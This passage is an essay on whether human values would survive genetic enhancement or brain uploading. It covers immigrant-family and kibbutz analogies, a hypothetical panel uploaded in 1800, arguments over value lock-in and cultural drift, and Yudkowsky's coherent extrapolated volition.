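### Children far more able than their parents

Very intelligent children already tend to be more intelligent than their parents. The correlation between one parent's IQ and a child's is about 0.42, so people with an IQ of 145 have parents who average about 119. Most of these families seem to manage, and parents can teach a child to keep promises without being more intelligent than the child. The gap could be larger for an enhanced child. If two parents of average intelligence had a child with an IQ of 150, the gap would be 50 points, about twice what is usual for people at that level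 today.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a companion to his case for amplifying human intelligence, Benson-Tilsen collects arguments against his own position. He warns that society might be worse at instilling values in people whose intelligence is so far outside the usual range, at providing them with friends and support, and at noticing when they were mistaken or lying. These people might also conclude that the adults around them did not live up to their own principles. Benson-Tilsen says he does not believe many of these arguments as stated, although some give him pause.

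Children of immigrants are a rough comparison, because they often learn the new country's language and customs much faster than their parents. The sociologists Alejandro Portes and Rubén Rumbaut (2001), who surveyed more than 5,000 such children in Florida and California, call this dissonant acculturation. Parents who need a twelve-year-old to talk to the landlord can lose some of their authority, and the child may turn to friends for guidance. An enhanced child who could out-argue her parents by age eight might do the same. But the immigrant children could also learn from other adults, such as teachers who knew the country better than they did, while a child far more capable than everyone around her might have no such teacher.

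She might also have few friends of similar ability. In a 1942 book, the psychologist Leta Hollingworth described her study of twelve children with IQs above 180. She thought that children with IQs between about 125 and 155 got on best in the world, while those far above found it hard to make friends their own age. Her scores used an older method that gave more extreme results, so these children would probably score lower today. Twelve children are also too few to support a general rule.

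The number of enhanced children would affect this problem. On a bell curve, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ of 160 or more, so a city with 10,000 births a year would produce such a child about once every three years. If enhancement raised one in a hundred of its newborns to that level, it would produce a hundred every year, enough to fill several school classes. A reply to kh's essay argues that the technology would spread slowly and that parents would use it to different degrees. Enhanced people would then form a continuum with everyone else, and a very able child could learn from adults who were only slightly less able.

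Another commenter suggests checking whether greater intelligence distorts the goals of people alive today. If it does, values that emerge at puberty might differ more between clever people and others than values from early childhood do. Researchers could also compare siblings to see whether those who are much more able than their parents have values less like their parents'. Either test would give some warning of problems within the present range of ability.

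The studies of twins, adoptees and gifted children all concern people whose abilities fall within the natural human range, and ordinary intelligence tests cannot measure much above 160. Researchers have no one to study who is comparable to a child whose parents both have IQs of 145 and whose own IQ has been raised by a further 50 points. Anyone confident that such a child would, or would not, learn values in the usual way is extrapolating.

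### Children raised together in an institution

Raising enhanced children together, as in the mass production Millidge imagines, would remove the variety that comes from separate homes. The table's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. C is the share of differences associated with the shared environment. If institutions differ from one another about as much as families do, the average value of a very large group raised together would typically lie √C standard deviations from the average of everyone else. That is 0.28 for the eight childhood values, where C is 0.08, and 0.42 for political attitudes. Adding more children would reduce this gap if they grew up in different homes, but not if they were raised together.

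If the children also had nearly the same genome, their genetic tendencies would not cancel out either. In the German study, identical twins' similarity accounted for about 35 percent of the variance in the childhood values, so the group would typically be √0.35, or about 0.59, standard deviations from the average on those values.

These figures probably underestimate how much an institution could shape children's values if it wanted to instil a doctrine. Twin studies cover ordinary families whose children meet people from other families every day. An institution could control children's friends, teachers and reading together, and could standardise many of the experiences that now differ from child to child.

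Israeli kibbutzim are some evidence that this works less well than its designers expect. In many of these collective farming communities, which had strongly egalitarian ideals, children slept in communal houses and saw their parents for a few hours a day. The founders hoped this would help create a new kind of cooperative person. Many who grew up that way wanted their own children at home, and by the end of the 1990s every kibbutz had given up the practice. But the children saw their parents daily and were free to leave, so a closed institution might keep more control. Millidge himself observes that people often recognise an authority's teaching as propaganda and conclude the opposite.

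The Ottoman janissaries are a more worrying case. From the late fourteenth century, officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them to be soldiers loyal only to the sultan. The corps became a political force with interests of its own, and in 1622 its members deposed Sultan Osman II, who was then murdered. By then many members had entered the corps in other ways, so childhood training does not fully explain its behavior. But a group of able people who had grown up together and depended on one another had become hard for its creators to control.

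Benson-Tilsen suggests that this problem could arise without an institution. A large early group of enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes and fail to check one another's flaws. In the German study of children, influences that twins shared other than their parents' values accounted for about seven times as much of the differences as parents' values did. Enhanced children from a hundred different homes could end up with much the same outlook if they all went to the same few selective schools and spent their evenings in the same online groups. Schools that mixed them with other children would make this less likely, though the children furthest ahead might most want each other's company.

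## Whether preserving values means fixing them

Genetically enhanced children who grew up mainly with one another might develop an outlook that none of their parents shared. An upload's operators could keep one person's outlook unchanged for centuries by repeatedly resetting the upload to its snapshot. Uploading would be the better choice if only fidelity mattered, but people who want human values to survive may not want them to stop changing.

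### A panel uploaded in 1800

Suppose brain scanning had existed in 1800 and a government had uploaded a hundred people, chosen as carefully as anyone then knew how, to settle moral questions for everyone else. In one history, operators reset the uploads to their original scans every evening, and the panel still governs in 2026. In the other, the uploads kept learning and handed their role to people they had taught, who revised the panel's values about as much as real societies have revised theirs.

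The reset panel would have kept many practices that almost everyone now rejects. In 1800 slavery was legal in most of the Americas, almost no women could vote, and a British court could hang a man for stealing a sheep. Most people today would say that the revised panel had served the original members better. But they grew up in something like the second history, and anyone raised under the reset panel would probably feel just as comfortable with its rulings.

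The members might have disagreed about which history preserved their values. Thomas Jefferson, an obvious candidate for such a panel, wrote to James Madison in 1789 that a constitution should expire after nineteen years. He had calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults living at any time would be dead by then, and he thought the dead had no right to bind the living. Madison replied that later generations owe something to earlier ones for the improvements they inherit, and that a government which kept expiring would command little respect.

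Jefferson's record on slavery suggests a further problem with resetting people. As Huston recalls in *How will the future judge us?*, Jefferson owned people, yet in a draft of the Declaration of Independence he called the slave trade a "cruel war against human nature itself". The historian Annette Gordon-Reed says that he knew slavery was wrong. A snapshot of Jefferson would contain both the principle and the habit of breaking it. If left running, he might eventually give up one or the other, but if operators reset him every evening, he would never resolve the contradiction.

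Some of what has changed since 1800 is knowledge and wealth. Hanson (2026), in *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, imagines giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, money and factual knowledge, but no contact with people of today. They would change many habits but keep their values. Hanson thinks they would still behave very differently from us, and he takes that remaining difference as a sign of how far values have moved.

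The same test would separate two kinds of revision in the second history. A panel member who sent his children to work because the family needed their wages would stop once he was rich, without feeling he had given anything up. A member who thought it good in itself for wives to obey their husbands would have no reason to change his mind on hearing about antibiotics, and would see later views of marriage as a loss.

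### kh's argument from similarity

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* offers a reason to think that people can change a good deal without losing what matters. kh reasons as follows:

1. An entity has values, and these vary more or less smoothly with how the entity is made.
2. Humanity's values are fairly good at present.
3. A somewhat modified humanity will therefore still have fairly good values.

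kh makes the same argument about somewhat modified individuals who grow up in somewhat modified societies. In kh's image, humanity has drawn the target of right values around the place where its own arrows landed, so shooting similar arrows in a similar way is a sensible way to hit it again.

If values vary smoothly, a small change in make-up can cause only a limited change in values:

change in values ≤ L × change in make-up

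where L is how sensitive values are to make-up. This limits each step, but the steps can add up. Suppose the average person's commitment to some value moves by 0.1 standard deviations in each generation. If the direction is random each time, the total after ten generations will typically be about 0.32 (0.1 × √10). If every move is in the same direction, it will be 1.0, and the average person in the tenth generation will hold the value more strongly than 84 percent of people in the first did. Genetic enhancement makes the second case more likely, since parents who select for intelligence in every generation push any associated values the same way each time.

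A lot also depends on what counts as a small change. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains would look almost the same even under a microscope, and their minds are similar when compared with the full range of possible minds.

This supports kh's first premise if "fairly good values" means values within the broad human range, where an enhanced person's values would almost certainly stay. But on that scale, the values of William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament against the British slave trade, were also close to those of the traders he opposed. kh seems to have this wider scale in mind, writing that if enhanced people formed their own state and killed everyone else, this would be very bad but would still be a human future. Someone worried about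 how enhanced people would treat ordinary people needs a much stronger assurance.

Values have changed a great deal since 1800, while genes have hardly changed. Smoothness can therefore hold only if society counts as part of what makes people who they are, as kh's version for individuals allows. If today's society is just a "somewhat modified" version of the one in 1800, then modest modification can produce values that the earlier people would have hated. If it is radically different, kh's argument does not cover changes as large as those of the past two centuries, and a society full of enhanced people might change faster.

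An accurate upload fits the argument better than any child does, at first, because it begins with almost exactly the original person's make-up. But L may be large for some parts of the brain, so a slight mistake in modelling the cells that govern motivation could matter more than a large one in the visual system.

Speed is another difficulty, since kh relies partly on biological enhancement being slow. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have plenty of time to think about each change to themselves, but everyone else would have almost none.

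### Whether the past two centuries were progress

Millidge argues that human values have changed so much that almost all earlier societies would see ours as a massive regression. He says nobody can check whether reflection has improved our values, because we have no second history to compare with ours and no standard that doesn't depend on somebody's values. People today may believe their values have improved, but an AI that had learned a distorted version of human morality would be equally satisfied with its own. If whatever future people come to value is right simply because they came to value it, he sees no reason not to say the same of AI.

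His objection also applies to kh's second premise. Someone in 1800 could have argued that humanity's values were fairly good, so a somewhat modified humanity would keep fairly good values. If that person's confidence was misplaced, ours may be too. If it was justified, then two centuries of ordinary change replaced one set of fairly good values with another that people in 1800 would have condemned.

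kh's answer depends on how a change comes about. If an AI that cared only about making some tiny molecular shape replaced humanity, this would not show that humanity had wanted the shapes all along. But if people reflected carefully, learned more, became better versions of themselves and then decided to make the shapes, kh thinks it plausible that this was the right thing to do. kh compares taking a course in linear algebra, or having gene therapy to learn more easily, with creating a new mind from scratch to take one's place. A person survives the first two, but the third is closer to suicide.

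The distinction is clear in those cases, but ordinary history falls between them. A woman born in 1990 did not give up the values of 1800 through reflection, because she never held them. Values change partly because new generations replace old ones and partly because people change their minds. kh avoids this problem by treating humanity as one agent that lives through many generations, but a critic could fairly say that this assumes the continuity in question. An upload left running is a much purer case of one mind revising its own views, so it would satisfy kh's test better than a family line could, as long as nobody had tampered with it.

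Millidge is right that nobody can check progress as a whole, but some parts of it can be examined separately. In the late 1780s, British campaigners against the slave trade circulated a diagram of captives packed into a ship called the *Brookes*. About 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792. Most of them presumably disapproved of cruelty already, and they learned how the ships carried captives. So their opposition to the trade looks like a correction by standards they already held. It would look less like one if the same facts had turned as many opponents of the trade into supporters.

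Other changes are harder to defend in this way. Hanson suggests that people often mistake a change in circumstances for a moral discovery. In his example, elites began to marry later because their education took longer. Observers admired them and concluded that mature people marry late because they know themselves better, so marrying young came to look like a fault. In *Moralized Trends Are Often Extended* (2026), he adds that seeing a trend as moral progress leads more people to join it. This is a hypothesis supported by a few examples, and he has not measured how often it happens. But it describes how a society could feel that it was improving whichever way its values changed.

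The same doubt applies to asking people what they would endorse on reflection, because if their conscience has drifted, reflection guided by it may approve of the drift. Hanson's *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle* argues that we should stop treating conscience as direct evidence about morality, in the way that courts treat a body or a video in a murder case. Hanson observes that most earlier societies also gave great weight to custom, ritual and law, which had at least lasted for some time. But people also have to use their conscience to judge other kinds of evidence, including when they decide that a custom's survival counts in its favour.

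### The case against lock-in

One of MacAskill's objections to lock-in, according to Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, is that later generations will probably have more insight than we do, just as we have more than earlier generations had, so we should not impose our judgments on them. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes his comparison of society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot. Once it cools, it may be beautiful or deformed, or it may shatter. He thinks history tends to show "early plasticity, later rigidity".

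The claim about greater insight depends on later generations being wiser, which Millidge doubts. MacAskill's second reason does not need this assumption. People who lock in an answer cannot reopen the question, so leaving it open lets them still settle it later. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), from the same blog, quotes him as saying that if lock-in has to happen, open-minded and exploratory values would be better than parochial ones, and that removing the risk would be better still.

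Openness has a cost, however, because people can revise a sound belief into a bad one. Suppose that in each century a society corrects 10 percent of its mistaken moral convictions and abandons 5 percent of its sound ones. In the long run, the share of its convictions that are sound will approach

sound share = correction rate / (correction rate + loss rate)

which is 0.10/0.15, or 67 percent. A society that began with 95 percent would have done better to freeze its values, and one that began with 50 percent would have done worse. To improve on 95 percent, a society would have to correct mistakes at more than nineteen times the rate at which it lost sound convictions.

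If kh is right that humanity's values are already good, people have less to gain and more to lose by revising them. But the panel of 1800 might also have judged 95 percent of its convictions correct, and its mistakes included slavery. Counting convictions also treats them as equally important, though a single permanent error could outweigh a hundred small improvements. The case for keeping values open seems strong mainly because people know so little about how good their current values are.

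*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's proposal for a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could debate how to live before doing anything irreversible. To get there, he would accept rules that protect free speech and stop any country from becoming too populous, rather than leave values to develop by themselves. He calls this the lock-in paradox, since people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

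Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations would be the most likely source of a permanent lock-in. He also doubts that immortality alone keeps values stable, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and their values often change. Stored snapshots weaken this second argument, because an institution that kept returning to a saved state could reverse such changes in a way firms can't. But they make the risk of lock-in by a central power more worrying, because a body set up to protect the long reflection could use them to stay in power.

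### The case that drift is dangerous

Hanson is at least as worried about values changing without anyone directing them. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reports that he said in a 2024 talk that he was "scared" by cultural drift, and he has written about it repeatedly since. His argument borrows from biology. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (2026), he states that cultures adapt only when there are many of them, the unsuccessful ones die out, and conditions change slowly enough for this to work.

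A few centuries ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them facing frequent war, plague and famine. Those cultures have merged first into about a hundred national ones, and then into a few world cultures that are too rich and peaceful to die out. Over the same period, the time the world economy takes to double has fallen from about a thousand years to about twenty. Companies can still try out different habits and fail, so corporate culture keeps improving. Basic morals are harder to test because a community punishes members who depart from them.

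Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. He says worldwide births peaked in 2016, and he expects population to start falling in about thirty years and innovation to slow to almost nothing afterwards. Meanwhile, the Amish population doubles about every twenty years. It is now roughly 400,000 in North America, and ten more doublings would bring it to about 400 million by the 2220s. Few populations grow that fast for that long, and some Amish children leave. But Hanson concludes that anyone who wants democracy, gender equality or open inquiry to last must build them into cultures that have enough children.

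His advice is to change the means and be conservative about the ends. That would have allowed the panel of 1800 to adopt vaccines and railways. Whether it would have allowed abolition depends on whether slavery was an end or a means, and slaveholders disagreed about this. In *More Fatal Conceits*, Hanson asks whether reason is good enough to overturn morals that cultures inherited from long selection. He quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought it could do so piece by piece and with humility.

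MacAskill has already objected that a society's fertility or economic growth does not make it morally better. The peasant cultures that survived Hanson's harsh selection included many that kept slaves. Selection would preserve whatever helped groups to last, which might not include some of the features he hopes to save, such as pacifism. Hanson would rather not return to wars and famines. As *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (2026) explains, he wants people to manage cultural evolution deliberately, and he complains that earlier advocates never said how to stop the managers from serving themselves. One of his ideas is to use speculative markets to estimate which choices would help a group succeed. Prices might be harder to corrupt than officials, but someone would first have to define success, and that definition would come as close to locking in a value as anything MacAskill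 fears.

Any attempt to resist drift in values needs a fixed standard. *Cultural Drift as X-Risk* (2021), a post on a small personal blog, argues that a society must be willing to call some future preferences wrong if it wants to avoid freely choosing slavery or extinction. Such a society would therefore need a moral standard that did not drift, and the post's author thinks people should adopt one only if it is true.

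In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel suggests a much looser limit, which is that a future civilisation should still be able to appreciate Shakespeare, whose plays depend on families, lovers and enemies that we recognise. Both versions of the 1800 panel would easily pass this test, so it would not help to choose between them. It might, however, rule out uploads that had edited away grief or jealousy.

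Hoel also fears that genetic enhancement would make people more selfish. He uses a rule from evolutionary biology under which an altruistic trait spreads if

rb + Be > c

where c is the cost to the altruist, rb is the benefit to relatives, weighted by how closely related they are, and Be is the further benefit to the group. Parents choosing a child's traits would have little reason to count Be. If a trait costs the child 1, brings relatives 0.4 and brings the group 0.9, evolution would favour it (1.3 > 1) but self-interested parents would select against it (0.4 < 1). The survey evidence is against him so far, since people who chose between hypothetical embryos avoided a raised risk of antisocial behaviour almost as strongly as heart disease. Avoiding a delinquent child is in the parents' own interest, though, and nobody has tested whether they would choose a son more likely to run into a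 burning house.

### Snapshots as an archive

Stored snapshots could help people detect drift in values without giving the old panels power to rule. A country could scan a varied panel of people every twenty years and keep the files. Once a decade, operators would start copies of several old panels, let people on opposing sides of current disputes brief them, and publish their reactions. The old panels would have no vote, and at most they might be able to delay a law, much as the British House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year.

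Such an archive would be most useful for detecting changes too slow to notice. Suppose that concern for outsiders falls by 0.05 standard deviations each decade, and that a government compares random panels of a hundred people. The difference between two panels' averages has a typical error of √(2/100), or 0.14 standard deviations, so comparing panels a decade apart would almost never reveal the change. Over a century the fall would be 0.5, about three and a half times the typical error. Recruiting the panels in the same way would also remove much of the selection bias from the comparison, since the volunteers in both years would be unusual in roughly the same ways.

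*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a way to work out what humanity would want after much more thought. It gives a reason to let distant minds object but not command, because a warning needs less agreement than an order. Yudkowsky was thinking of our future selves, who might understand far more than we do. If they valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we could not follow, he would not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he would stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

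The principle works less well for minds from the past, because the existing state of affairs can itself be wrong. A panel from 1800 with the power to stop changes could have prolonged slavery by objecting to its abolition. Its objections to the loss of religious belief or of large families might still deserve a hearing, and so might its surprise at how many old people live alone. The archive would be valuable because people today would have to explain themselves to someone they could not accuse of following current fashion.

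It would also be a strange thing to do to the people in the files. Each copy would wake to learn that everyone it had loved was dead, and after it gave evidence, someone would have to give it a new life or delete it. For everyone else, the greatest danger might be deferring to the copies. American judges argue about what the framers of the Constitution meant, and if they could ask Madison himself, they might let him settle the case. A society of genetically enhanced people could not build such an archive without uploading, because, as Millidge points out, a living brain has no saved states to return to. It would have to rely on letters, recordings and its oldest members.

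### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid making today's moral opinions permanent. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Anyone helping Fred should give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extended this idea to all of humanity. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should work this out and act only where the extrapolated wishes agreed.

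A strong and settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent, so agreement here would not mean a simple majority. Yudkowsky was unsure about such details, and by the end of the same paper he moved these rules out of the starting design because they could make the first version too hard to replace. He intended the procedure only as a first step, for asking humanity what should come next.

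Yudkowsky also wanted the process to find moral mistakes before people made them permanent. He imagines discovering that something people now consider normal is a crime comparable to slavery, and gives sending children to school as a possible example. Under this approach, the panel of 1800 would give a verdict on slavery that its members might reach only after much more thought. But Yudkowsky assumes that morality has improved greatly over the past few thousand years, and Millidge would ask how he knows that.

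Yudkowsky gives the programmers no extra influence, although they would be the easiest people to consult. He calls them ordinary people with no special claim, and says that even the wisest humans might be wrong and that humanity might outgrow their philosophy. He also considers a man called Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Anyone else who wants special treatment cannot make sure that the programmers will choose him over Dennis, so he does best to advise the programmers to ignore all such claims. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says that the builders should combine the positions that the whole species might reach after reflection, and should not impress their own values on the system.

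The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks these programmers resemble a group that C. S. Lewis warned about in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis predicted that one generation would eventually gain the power, through eugenics and scientific education, to decide what all its descendants were like. He called the few people in charge "the conditioners". He wrote that good teachers pass on a morality they also obey, as old birds teach young ones to fly. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, shaping the young for purposes the young know nothing about.

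Carlsmith thinks Lewis was wrong about many things, including his claim that only belief in an objective morality can save people from tyranny. But he accepts that even a fully democratic decision by one generation will involve a tiny number of people compared with all those it affects. Yudkowsky's method includes everyone alive when it starts. If someone had used it in 1800, it would have included about a billion people and left out the eight billion alive now.

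### Whether reflection would lead people to agree

That omission would not matter if the billion people of 1800 and the eight billion of today would reach the same conclusions after enough thought. By the same reasoning, uploading a narrow group would do little harm as long as its members were free to keep thinking. Yudkowsky, however, writes that different starting definitions might all lead to much the same end point, or might settle into different, self-consistent ones.

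Some evidence suggests that discussion narrows disagreement. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought a representative sample of about 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend and gave them balanced briefings and time to talk. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. But these were policy questions, on which new facts can change minds, and the participants shared a country and a language.

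Moral philosophers have spent much longer reflecting, and they still disagree about the basic questions. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, roughly a third each favoured theories of ethics based on duties, consequences and virtues. Perhaps a few decades of thought are not enough to reach agreement, or perhaps careful people who begin with different intuitions build them into different theories.

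Agreement within a group would not settle the matter. In a simple model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of the people they listen to. Suppose members of a group rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10, and everyone gives every opinion equal weight. They will all end up at the group's initial average. A group that starts with an average of 3 will therefore agree on 3 and one that starts with an average of 7 will agree on 7, though members of both may feel that reflection has led them to the truth.

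Breadth therefore matters less only if people would reach the same answer wherever they started, and nobody knows whether they would. A broad group seems safer. If everyone would converge, it would reach the same conclusions as a narrow group, perhaps more slowly. If not, a narrow group's starting values would determine the outcome for everyone. Breadth could also speed up reflection by including people who had reason to question what others took for granted. A panel of planters and statesmen in 1800 might have needed decades to give up slavery, but a panel that included enslaved people would have heard the case against it from the start.
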